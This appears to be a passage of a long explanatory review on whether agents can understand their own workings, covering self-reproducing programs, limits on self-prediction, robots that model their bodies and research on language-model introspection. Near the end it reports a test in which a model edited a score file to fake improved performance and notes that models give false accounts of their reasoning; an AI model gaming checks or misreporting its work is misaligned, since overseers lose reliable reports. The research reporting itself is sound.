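An outer limit that forbids specific harms leaves far more room for new behaviour than one that permits only behaviour with a safety record. The lava shield allows any new route that keeps a safe distance from the lava, but the cautious rule for the delivery robot blocks every new route. Trained refusals tend to block harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and these harmless requests are often unusual. Limits on communication don't restrict what each agent does on its own, but they can prevent new forms of cooperation. A welfare score based on existing tasks won't measure that loss.

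Staged testing is the only one of these approaches that can show how much value has been lost to a limit. Suppose the delivery company thinks there is a 5% chance that the untried route is safe and worth 12. If it is, the company gains 6 on every future trip. Over 1,000 trips, a trial is worth 0.05 × 6 × 1,000 = 300 on average, so the company should run one if it can do so safely for less than that. If the robot will need the route only ten times, the trial is worth 3, and keeping the cautious limit is probably better.

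## Could an agent understand its own primitives in principle?

In principle, an agent can have a complete and correct description of the parts and rules that make it up. But it can't always use this description to predict its own behaviour, and it can't record its entire current state in one part of itself. Even with full access to its parts, it may not be able to explain what they do together.

"Understanding" one's own primitives can mean at least four things:

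- Description: having a correct account of one's parts and the rules they follow.
- Prediction: working out from that account what one will do.
- Sensing: detecting directly what one's parts are doing.
- Control: being able to change one's parts.

An agent can have some of these without the others. A medical student can describe a neuron in detail but can't feel the ones in their own head. Someone who drinks coffee changes how their neurons work, whether or not they know what a neuron is. The Darwin Gödel Machine can read and rewrite its own scaffold, but has to test each change to find out whether it helps.

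### A program that contains its own description

It may seem impossible for anything to contain a complete description of itself, because the description would have to include a description of the description, and so on for ever. Programs avoid this by using one piece of text in two ways. Here is a complete program in the language Python that takes no input and prints its own text:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
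print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template under the name s. The second line prints the template, replacing "%r" with a quoted copy of the template. In the template, "\n" starts a new line and "%%" prints as a single "%". The output is the same two lines, and the template needs only a marked place for a copy of itself to produce them, so it doesn't have to contain the copy.

The mathematician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that programs can do much more with their own text than print it. Take any computation Q with two inputs, the text of a program and some other data y. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that some program e satisfies:

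e(y) = Q(e, y)

In other words, e does to its own text whatever Q does to the text of any program. If Q counts a program's instructions, e counts its own. The proof constructs e in three steps:

1. Let s(p, x) be the text of program p with x already filled in as its first input. Writing a program that does this filling-in is easy.
2. Write a program d that takes x and y and computes Q(s(x, x), y).
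3. Let e be s(d, d), which is d with its own text filled in.

Running e on y is the same as running d on the inputs d and y. By step 2, this gives Q(s(d, d), y), which is Q(e, y).

Logic therefore doesn't prevent an agent from having a full description of its own program and using it in calculations. But the theorem shows only that such programs exist, not that an agent without a description could discover one or check whether a description someone gave it was correct.

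John von Neumann worked out a mechanical version of the same idea in the 1940s. He designed a machine that builds a copy of itself in a grid of cells, similar to the Game of Life but with 29 states per cell. The machine has a constructor that builds whatever a tape describes, a copier that duplicates the tape without interpreting it, and a controller that runs them in turn. The tape describes these three parts but not itself, so the constructor builds the new machine's parts and the copier supplies its tape. Living cells also use DNA in both ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it before they divide.

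In von Neumann's design, the description also provides control. Changing a part's description on the tape produces a new machine with the altered part, and that machine passes the change on to its own copies.

### Acting against a prediction

Having the text of a program doesn't guarantee an answer to every question about what the program will do. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, extends the halting problem to nearly all such questions. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no general method can always tell from a program's text whether it behaves that way. An agent can still know a lot about its own program, because the theorem only rules out a method that works for every program.

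An agent can't predict its next decision by running its own program step by step if this simulation is part of how it decides. The simulated agent would have to start its own simulation, and so on, so the agent would never reach a decision. To predict its decision, it would need a shortcut, which a computationally irreducible program doesn't have.

Shortcuts don't help if the agent reacts to the prediction. Suppose an agent can press a left or a right button, and someone first shows it a prediction of which one it will press. If the agent always presses the other button, every prediction it sees will be false, however much the predictor knows.

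Suppose an agent sees a prediction that it will go left or right, then does the opposite. Let f(p) be what the agent does after seeing prediction p. A correct prediction must satisfy f(p) = p, but f(left) = right and f(right) = left. This is a diagonal argument, like the proof that the halting problem is undecidable, and it works even if nobody shows the agent a prediction. By Kleene's recursion theorem, a programmer could write an agent that runs any given forecasting program on its own source code and then does the opposite of the forecast, so no forecasting program can be right about every agent.

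The argument still allows many kinds of prediction:

- An observer who keeps the prediction secret can be right every time.
- An agent that doesn't defy predictions can see a correct one.
- The contrary agent can know that it always presses the opposite button. This is a complete and correct account of how it responds to predictions.
- A prediction can sometimes allow for its own effect. Suppose that an agent sees a probability p that it will press the left button, and then presses it with probability 1 − p/2. A prediction of 2/3 is correct, because 1 − 1/3 = 2/3.

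A prediction of this last kind exists whenever the agent's response changes smoothly with p, but not for an agent that presses left if p is below 0.5 and right otherwise, because that agent's response jumps at 0.5.

### Questions that a device can't answer about itself

In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) applied similar reasoning to observation and memory as well as prediction. Let u be a complete history of the universe. A device is a pair of functions of u, where X(u) gives its set-up, including the question someone asks it, and Y(u) gives its yes-or-no answer. The device infers a quantity Γ if, for every possible value γ, some set-up guarantees a correct answer to "Does Γ equal γ?"

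No device can infer its own answer. To do so, it would need a set-up that guarantees a correct answer to "Is your answer no?", but both "yes" and "no" would be wrong. More time or computing power wouldn't help, and the result doesn't depend on the laws of physics. Wolpert argues that, in this limited sense, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace was wrong to claim that someone who knew enough about the present could predict the future without error.

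Two devices can't fully get round this by inferring each other's answers. Suppose that someone asks device A "Will B answer yes?" and device B "Will A answer no?" If both are right, then A answering "yes" means that B answers "yes", which means that A answers "no". Similarly, A answering "no" means that B answers "no", which means that A answers "yes". Both cases are contradictory, so at least one device must be wrong. The proof assumes that any set-up of one device is compatible with any set-up of the other. It doesn't rule out A inferring B's answers, as long as B can't infer A's.

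*Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) presents these limits as extensions of the paradox of Epimenides, a Cretan who said that all Cretans were liars. The paper covers control as well as observation, prediction and memory.

The limits only rule out a guarantee that a device will answer every question about a quantity correctly, and the contradictions come from questions that refer to the device's own answer. A question about how many sensors an agent has doesn't do this, so the agent may be able to answer it. Wolpert also proves that for any single quantity, some possible device can infer it, and acknowledges that the limits often don't matter in practice. He rejects the claim that a prediction can never account for the effect of someone learning it, because he thinks established methods in control engineering refute it.

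### Recording one's own state

A program's state changes as it runs, even if its text stays the same. *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (Breuer, 1995) proves that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. This holds for classical and quantum systems, whether or not they involve chance.

For classical systems, *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) gives the simple reason that the observer has fewer degrees of freedom than the whole. When two states of the whole differ only outside the observer, the observer is in the same state in both, so any record it holds is also the same.

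The argument also applies within an agent if we treat its self-model, its internal representation of its own parts, as the observer. Suppose an agent has 1,000 bits of memory and uses 100 of them for its self-model. The agent has 2^1000 possible states but the self-model has only 2^100, so each self-model state must represent 2^900 agent states on average.

This limit assumes that the self-model is only part of the agent and must hold the whole record at one moment and distinguish every possible state. An agent could still record a few chosen parts exactly, or use a summary that leaves out irrelevant detail. It could also inspect unchanging parts one at a time. For example, a language-model agent with access to its weights file could read it in pieces. An outside observer with enough memory could record the agent's whole state.

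Aerts (2005), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, uses a diagonal argument to show that no observer can perfectly observe its own state, because it would also have to establish whether its observations are perfect. A perfect observer here must be right whatever state it is in and be able to reverse any yes-or-no test. Aerts allows that an observer can still be right with high probability. A second observer could check the first, but would face the same problem with its own observations.

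### An observer inside a row of cells

An agent that starts without a description of its primitives has to learn about them from what happens around and inside it. For example, an observer inside one of the rows of cells that Wolfram studied might know that each cell's next value depends only on its neighbourhood (the cell and its two neighbours), but not which of the 256 possible rules applies. If it can see the cells, it learns one entry in the rule each time it sees a new pattern of values in a neighbourhood and the value that follows. Once it has seen all eight patterns, it knows the rule.

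Suppose the rule is 184, the traffic model in which each 1 is a car that moves right if the next cell is free. Two cars are driving with one empty cell between them, and the rest of the road is empty:

```
start     0 1 0 1 0 0 0 0
tick 1    0 0 1 0 1 0 0 0
tick 2    0 0 0 1 0 1 0 0
```

Only five neighbourhoods ever occur:

| Neighbourhood | Next value of the middle cell |
|---|---|
| 000 | 0 |
| 001 | 0 |
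| 010 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 |
| 011, 110 and 111 | never seen |

Each of the three missing entries could be 0 or 1, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules fit everything that happens: 48, 56, 112, 120, 176, 184, 240 and 248. Under rule 240, for example, every car moves right even if the next cell is occupied. This differs from rule 184 only when two cars are adjacent. Watching for longer wouldn't help, because cars that start with gaps between them never catch up with each other.

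Two cars are too simple to form an observer, but a more complicated pattern would have the same difficulty with any neighbourhood that never occurred. It could try to produce the missing neighbourhoods by rearranging cells, but it is made of cells itself and can only do what the rule and the starting row lead to. In a row that starts without adjacent cars, no experiment can create a traffic jam. All eight rules give such a row the same future, so an observer could predict everything that happened there without knowing which of them applied.

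An observer could also mistake a summary for a primitive. Israeli and Goldenfeld's summary of rule 146 groups cells into blocks of three and follows rule 128 exactly when sampled every third tick. An observer that could detect only these summaries would find a simple rule that never failed, and would have no evidence of the cells underneath. An agent could realistically face this problem, because its sensors usually consist of many small parts and may respond only to the combined effect of many other parts.

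### Full access without an explanation

Even an observer that could see every part might not understand what the parts do together. Jonas and Kording (2017) tested this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* using the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers such as the Apple I. Engineers understand it at every level. Its 3,510 transistors form logic gates, the gates form circuits such as adders, and these circuits carry out a program's instructions one after another.

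Other researchers had photographed the chip, reconstructed its wiring and written a simulator that shows the state of every transistor and wire. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They then analysed the data with standard neuroscience methods to see whether these would reveal how the chip works.

In one test, they forced each transistor to stay on and checked whether the games still got as far as drawing their first image:

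| Effect of the damage | Transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still started | 1,565 |
| One game failed | 186 |
| Two games failed | 200 |
| All three games failed | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the chip's total.) The transistors all perform simple functions, such as helping to add numbers, and none is specialised for a game. A neuroscientist might still conclude that some of the 186 were "Donkey Kong transistors", because Donkey Kong happened to need their functions while it was starting.

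The other methods had similar problems. Some transistors seemed to respond to the brightness of the latest point on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. A method for finding which regions influence each other identified some real connections and missed others. Another method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some of which matched the chip's clock and the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. These matches were correct, but they didn't reveal how the chip processes information.

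Jonas and Kording conclude that unlimited data isn't enough for understanding. *A dynamical perspective*, a review of research on how cells control their genes, describes a similar gap. Biologists in that field have learned a great deal from measurements but often can't explain the underlying mechanism. This implies that an agent could read all its weights and still not know how they produce its behaviour.

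### How far the microprocessor result applies

The most important reply is that people do understand this microprocessor, so its parts can be explained and the study shows only that certain methods failed to explain them. Jonas and Kording agree, writing that they would have known what to look for if they had started with the idea that processors contain adders. An agent might therefore understand its own primitives if it had good theories about its organisation, but data alone would not be enough.

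The study's conditions were also restrictive, because the simulated chip only started up games and the researchers didn't control which instruction it was carrying out at any moment. They suggest that damaging transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. They also judged for themselves whether the results amounted to understanding, already knowing how the chip worked. In a stronger test, neuroscientists would have analysed the data without knowing what it came from.

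It is also unclear how well the result carries over to brains or neural networks. A small team designed the chip in modules with clear functions, which the parts of an evolved or trained system may lack, so a trained agent could be harder to explain than the chip. Jonas and Kording note that artificial neural networks were still poorly understood at the time of their paper, even though researchers can inspect every part.

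Some of the explanation may also be outside the parts. The chip's wiring contains nothing about Donkey Kong, because the game's program is in a separate memory. Similarly, a full account of a language model's weights would leave out the scaffold, the instructions and the other agents that help determine what the model does.

An agent that could run copies of itself would have an advantage over the researchers who studied the chip. It could make a copy repeat one operation, change parts of the copy and observe the effects without risking damage to itself. Copying doesn't require a self-model large enough to represent every state, just as von Neumann's copier doesn't have to interpret the tape. It does require enough memory outside the agent. If the agent is deterministic, it could also learn how it would respond to an input by giving that input to a copy. But after watching the copy, the agent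 would know something the copy hadn't known, so it might act differently.

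## What do present agents know about how they work?

Robots can learn useful models of their own bodies, and some coding agents can read and rewrite the programs that run them. Language models' knowledge of their own workings is much more limited. They can sometimes detect a concept researchers have inserted into their internal activity, but they can also give a false account of how they reached an answer. These findings cover different senses of understanding (description, prediction, sensing and control), and an agent that does well on one may do badly on another.

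### A robot that worked out its own shape

In 2006, engineers at Cornell University built a four-legged robot that had to discover how its body was put together. It had eight motorised joints, a sensor for the angle of each joint and two for the tilt of its body. Its program started with the assumption that the body was a flat arrangement of eight limbs, but had no information about which limb was attached to which.

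The program learned by repeating three steps:

1. The robot made a movement, at first a random one, and the program recorded how the body tilted.
2. The program adjusted 15 candidate self-models, each a small simulated robot, to reproduce all the readings so far.
3. It searched for a movement whose result the candidates disagreed about most, and the robot made that movement next.

If one candidate predicts that a movement will tilt the body left and another predicts right, the robot can make the movement and get evidence against at least one of them. It learns little from a movement if all the candidates predict the same tilt. The observer in the row of traffic cells could not run such an experiment.

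The engineers compared this method with two that chose movements at random. Each had 16 movements and about the same amount of computing.

| Choice of movements | Runs that found the right layout | Average error of the self-model | Average error in the length of a damaged leg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, with all modelling at the end | 7 of 30 | 9.6 cm | 5.6 cm |
| Random, with modelling after each movement | 8 of 30 | 9.7 cm | 4.6 cm |
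| Greatest disagreement | 13 of 30 | 7.3 cm | 2.2 cm |

The difference between 8 and 13 successes could be chance, but the difference in average error is too large to be chance. Even the best method got the layout wrong in 17 of 30 runs. The robot couldn't check its self-model against its real body, but agreement between candidate models was a rough guide to their accuracy (a correlation of 0.43).

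The engineers took the run whose candidates agreed most and used its best self-model to plan ways of walking. The real robot moved forwards fairly consistently, although not exactly as far as predicted. When the engineers removed the lower part of one leg, the program re-estimated the limb lengths and found a new way to walk. It kept the layout it had already inferred, so modelling the damaged robot was easier than modelling the intact one.

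The robot thus acquired a description of how its parts were connected, and could use it to predict and control its movements. The engineers supplied the idea that a body consists of limbs and joints, and the program could not discover what a motor is made of.

### Learning a body from video

In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023) used a camera instead of tilt sensors. Lipson had also worked on the Cornell robot. The new robots were four-jointed arms that moved in front of a single ordinary camera. The researchers trained a neural network on up to 10,000 small images, each paired with the joint angles at that moment.

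The network receives the joint angles and a point in space. It estimates whether the arm fills that point and whether the camera can see it there. The program can then predict an image from these estimates. For each pixel, it follows a line out from the camera, takes 64 points along it and adds up:

pixel = Σ (filled × visible)

Suppose the line enters the arm at the 20th point and leaves at the 25th. The camera sees only the front surface, so the product should be close to 1 at the 20th point and 0 everywhere else, which marks the pixel as part of the arm. If the line misses the arm, every product is 0. Training reduces the difference between the predicted silhouette and the real one, so the network learns a solid shape from flat images without being given the shape.

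On 2,000 new images, the network's predictions were more accurate than reusing the training image with the most similar joint angles. One arm used its self-model to trace a spiral and steer around obstacles whose positions it had been given. Hu and colleagues then replaced a link in the arm with a bent one. The predicted silhouette no longer matched the camera image, which revealed the damage, and retraining on new images reduced the error.

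The method needs more help than this suggests. The arms were black and blue against a plain background, which made them easy to pick out. The researchers also built the way the first two joints rotate into the network, although they describe their method as needing no prior knowledge of the hardware. They measured accuracy only on flat images, so they did not directly measure how well the network captures the arms' three-dimensional shape.

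The arm has knowledge about itself but no special access to itself, because any other machine with the same video and joint angles could have learned the same model. To introspect, an agent must be able to report its internal states by some route other than watching itself from outside. Most research on introspection in agents concerns language models.

### How a model adds, and how it claims to add

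The clearest example of a model describing itself falsely involves a simple sum. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, adds 36 and 59. A language model processes text in a series of stages called layers, and the numbers it computes along the way are its activations, which, unlike its weights, change with every input. The researchers built a more readable substitute for the network out of "features", which often correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced which features led to the answer.

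They found two parallel paths. One combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" to estimate a sum near 92. The other finds the exact last digit, using the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. If "near 92" means 88 to 97, the only number in that range ending in 5 is 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. This is how schools teach addition. But when the researchers traced the calculation in this longer conversation, they found the same features as before.

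Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to differences in how the model learned the two skills. It learned to explain addition by imitating people's descriptions of their own methods in its training text, but it learned to add because training strengthened whatever produced the right number. Ordinary training does little to make the explanation match the calculation.

The researchers' method gives a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the readable substitute is an imperfect copy of the model, so it could have missed a carrying step. But changing features in the original model had the effects they expected. In one test, the model was completing a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. It could find the year by adding 36 to 1959, and it predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the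 prediction became 1998.

The model can, however, act on some information about what it knows, even if it can't describe how it does so. When someone asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model doesn't recognise the invented-sounding name. Features linked to being unable to answer become active, and it declines to guess. Lindsey and colleagues propose that these features are active by default and that a familiar name suppresses them.

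### Planting a concept

A true self-report doesn't prove introspection either. A model can correctly state that it is a language model because its training taught it to, without examining anything. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore sets four conditions for a report of an internal state:

- Accuracy: the report is true.
- Grounding: if the state had been different, the report would have changed with it.
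- Internality: the state affects the report directly, and the model isn't just drawing conclusions from what it has already written.
- Metacognitive representation: the model registers that it is in the state before it reports it, instead of simply blurting out the contents.

To test for these, Lindsey planted concepts in the activations of several Claude models. For each of 50 words, the researcher recorded the activations when a prompt asked the model to talk about that word, then subtracted the average for other words. The difference, v, is a pattern that represents the concept. Adding it to the model's activations h while the model answers a question gives:

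h′ = h + sv

Here s is the strength of the injection. The prompt explained that a thought might have been injected and asked whether the model detected one and what it was about. To succeed, the model had to answer yes, name the right concept, and report the detection before mentioning the word, because otherwise it could have worked out the concept from its own text.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time with the best settings, which were a moderate injection strength and a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect a thought. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%, but that is far below 20%, and a false alarm would rarely name the right word.

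An injection might also make the model more likely to answer yes to any question. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same concepts while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with no. The model didn't answer yes more often.

In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. The concept had clearly reached its output, but the model hadn't recognised it as an injected thought. At high injection strengths, the concept dominated its response and the model sometimes wrote nonsense. The results also depended heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the rate of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 responses gave any sign of identifying the concept.

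A different experiment tested whether models use this ability without being asked to introspect. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as the model's answer. When asked about it afterwards, the model usually called the answer an accident. But if Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into the activations that came before the answer, the model tended to accept the word as intended. It seems to have used its earlier activations to decide whether the answer was its own, and the injected concept led it to the wrong conclusion.

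Models also had some control over their activations. When Lindsey told them to think about aquariums while copying an unrelated sentence, the activation pattern for aquariums became stronger. When they were told not to think about aquariums, the pattern was still stronger than usual, but weaker than when they were told to.

These experiments are mainly evidence of sensing. The models sensed whole concepts, each a summary of many numbers, and the tests don't show that a model can detect any of those numbers individually. In this respect, a model is like an observer who sees rule 146 only in blocks of three cells. Lindsey also acknowledges having no direct evidence for the fourth condition, and warns that models may invent the vivid details they add, such as how an injected thought "feels".

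The ability also seems to depend on the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Models that had only learned to predict text raised so many false alarms that they did no better than chance. All of the models tested predate Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the 20% figure is a poor guide to current ones.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a modified version of the test, in which the prompt tells the model that half the trials contain an injection. It scores noticing an injection separately from naming the concept, and adds a test in which the model must name a concept whether or not it noticed one. Separate scores are useful because a model can do one without the other. In Lindsey's experiments, Opus 4.1 reported a thought in 9 of 100 trials with a strong random pattern, which had no known meaning for it to name.

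### Would another model know just as much?

A model with special access to its own states should be able to report facts about itself that a similar model couldn't work out. Song and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this with 21 openly available models. A language model assigns a probability to every string of words. Researchers can read these probabilities directly, which lets them measure what the model has learned about grammar without relying on its answers to questions.

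Suppose model A gives a higher probability to "the keys are here" than to "the keys is here" and, when asked which sentence is grammatical, picks the first. The answer matches A's probabilities, but A could have reached it from general knowledge of English, as any other model could. Song and Mahowald therefore compared pairs of models with nearly identical knowledge, testing whether each model's answers matched its own probabilities better than they matched the other model's. They found no sign that models have special access to their own probabilities.

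This is compatible with Lindsey's result. An injected concept is an unusually strong disturbance, and Lindsey prompted the model to look for it. The probabilities that Song and Mahowald studied are part of a model's ordinary processing, which is closer to what an agent would need to know about in practice. The two studies also used different models.

*Looking Inward* (2024) describes training models to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical questions. The models could do this for some short answers, but for several features of longer answers they did no better than always guessing their most common behaviour. They also had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or a follow-up question would sway them, and the training didn't clearly improve their scores on other tests of self-knowledge.

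The researchers suggest that a model predicts itself by quickly simulating its answer. That would explain the failures, since the model may be unable to simulate a long answer before writing the first word of its prediction. This limit would also make self-prediction much less useful for agents, whose work can involve hundreds of steps.

The best evidence for special access comes from models trained to explain themselves. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trained models to describe what information a feature carries, how internal activations affect each other and the output, and which parts of an input influenced an answer. The correct answers used in training came from existing methods for studying networks. After tens of thousands of examples, the models could explain some cases they hadn't trained on.

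Li and colleagues then compared models' explanations of themselves with other models' explanations of them. The self-explanations were generally better, even when the other model was considerably more capable. If the task only required writing plausible explanations, the more capable model should have done better. The researchers conclude that a model succeeds on new cases partly because it has access to its own internals.

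This training addresses the weakness that the addition example exposed, because the model learns from explanations that match its own calculations instead of people's explanations of theirs. But the model can only become as accurate as the methods that supplied the answers. If those methods miss a path through the network, the model will learn to leave it out too.

### What a model can put into words

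Some of these results would make sense if a model could report one part of its internal activity and not the rest. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, present evidence for a division of this kind. They looked for patterns of activity that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either now or later. To find them, they calculated for each layer ℓ:

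J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t is the list of activations at layer ℓ when the model processes the word at position t, and h_final,t′ is the list at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in the first shifts the second. E averages over positions and 1,000 texts, which removes effects specific to one context. Multiplying the current activations by J_ℓ and applying the model's usual final step gives a score for every word in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those the activations make the model more likely to say at some point.

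This tool is called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, and the combinations of a few such patterns are called the J-space. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that the J-space holds a few dozen concepts at a time and makes up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity.

In one test, the researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, the lens showed "soccer". When they replaced that pattern with the one for "rugby", Claude answered "rugby". They also asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Replacing the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6, although neither word appeared in the question or the answer, so Claude was using the pattern to reason as well as to report.

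The most revealing test used a passage in Spanish. The researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space and gave Claude three tasks:

| Task | Result after the swap |
|---|---|
| Name the language | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish, as before |

All three tasks required the model to identify the language, but only the first two depended on the pattern it could put into words. When the researchers removed all the J-space contents, Claude still wrote fluently and classified the mood of a text about as well as before, but its accuracy on multi-step problems fell almost to zero.

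This could explain why a model reports its calculations so badly. When researchers asked Claude to work out 3² − 2 silently, "nine" appeared in the J-space and then "seven". A model may therefore be able to report intermediate results but not the mechanisms that produce them. In the addition example, the rough estimate and the memorised last digit could be part of those mechanisms. The two studies used different methods and largely different models, so this explanation still needs testing on the addition problem.

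Part of the result is true by design. Gurnee and colleagues chose the patterns because they make the model likely to say certain words, so it isn't surprising that the model can name them. The same applies to a test in which they injected the pattern for "lightning" and Claude reported a thought about lightning. But the patterns also drive reasoning and are used in many different tasks, which the selection method didn't guarantee. The basic version of the lens misses concepts that don't correspond to a single word or piece of a word.

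The division resembles the one in global workspace theory, in which information in the human brain becomes consciously accessible once it enters a small channel that many specialised systems share. Gurnee and colleagues compare only the functions of the two and take no position on whether a model has experiences. Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory, discuss that question in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026).

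Claude's descriptions of its own experience are weak evidence either way. Without the J-space, they became flat and mechanical, but so did its descriptions of what an imagined person was feeling. The J-space seems to support writing about experience in general.

A model also may not report everything it could. In a test before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model had to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. As it wrote the false values, the lens showed "manipulation". Anthropic uses the lens to look for such cases because a model's own account may leave them out.

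### Agents that edit their own program

A language-model agent also has a scaffold, which it can read in full. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own scaffold, but one step of the process is handcrafted. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine to remove a limit that most self-improving systems share. These systems usually have one agent that does the tasks and a second, fixed agent that improves the first, so the second agent's design limits what the first can become. Adding a third agent to improve the second only moves the problem up a level.

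A hyperagent avoids the regress by putting the agent that does tasks and the agent that improves it into one program that it can edit. It can then improve the part that makes improvements with the same methods it uses to improve its work on tasks. This is possible for the same reason that a program can print its own text. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, a hyperagent keeps an archive of earlier versions.

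An agent that can read its scaffold's code can describe how it works far better than language models have through introspection. Suppose the scaffold cuts off every search result after 1,000 characters. The agent can find the line of code that does this, see exactly why it keeps missing information, and raise the limit. Its explanation of the problem will be correct, and it doesn't need introspection to reach it.

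But the language model's weights aren't in that text. If the agent misses information because the model picks poor search terms, reading the scaffold won't explain why the model picks them. The agent could add an instruction to try several terms and find that this helps, without learning anything about the cause. To examine the weights, it would need access to the weights file and tools for interpreting it.

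An agent can also improve its scaffold without understanding it well, by trying many edits and keeping the useful ones. To test understanding directly, researchers could have the agent predict the effect of each edit before running it, then compare its predictions with those of a different model that had read the same program.
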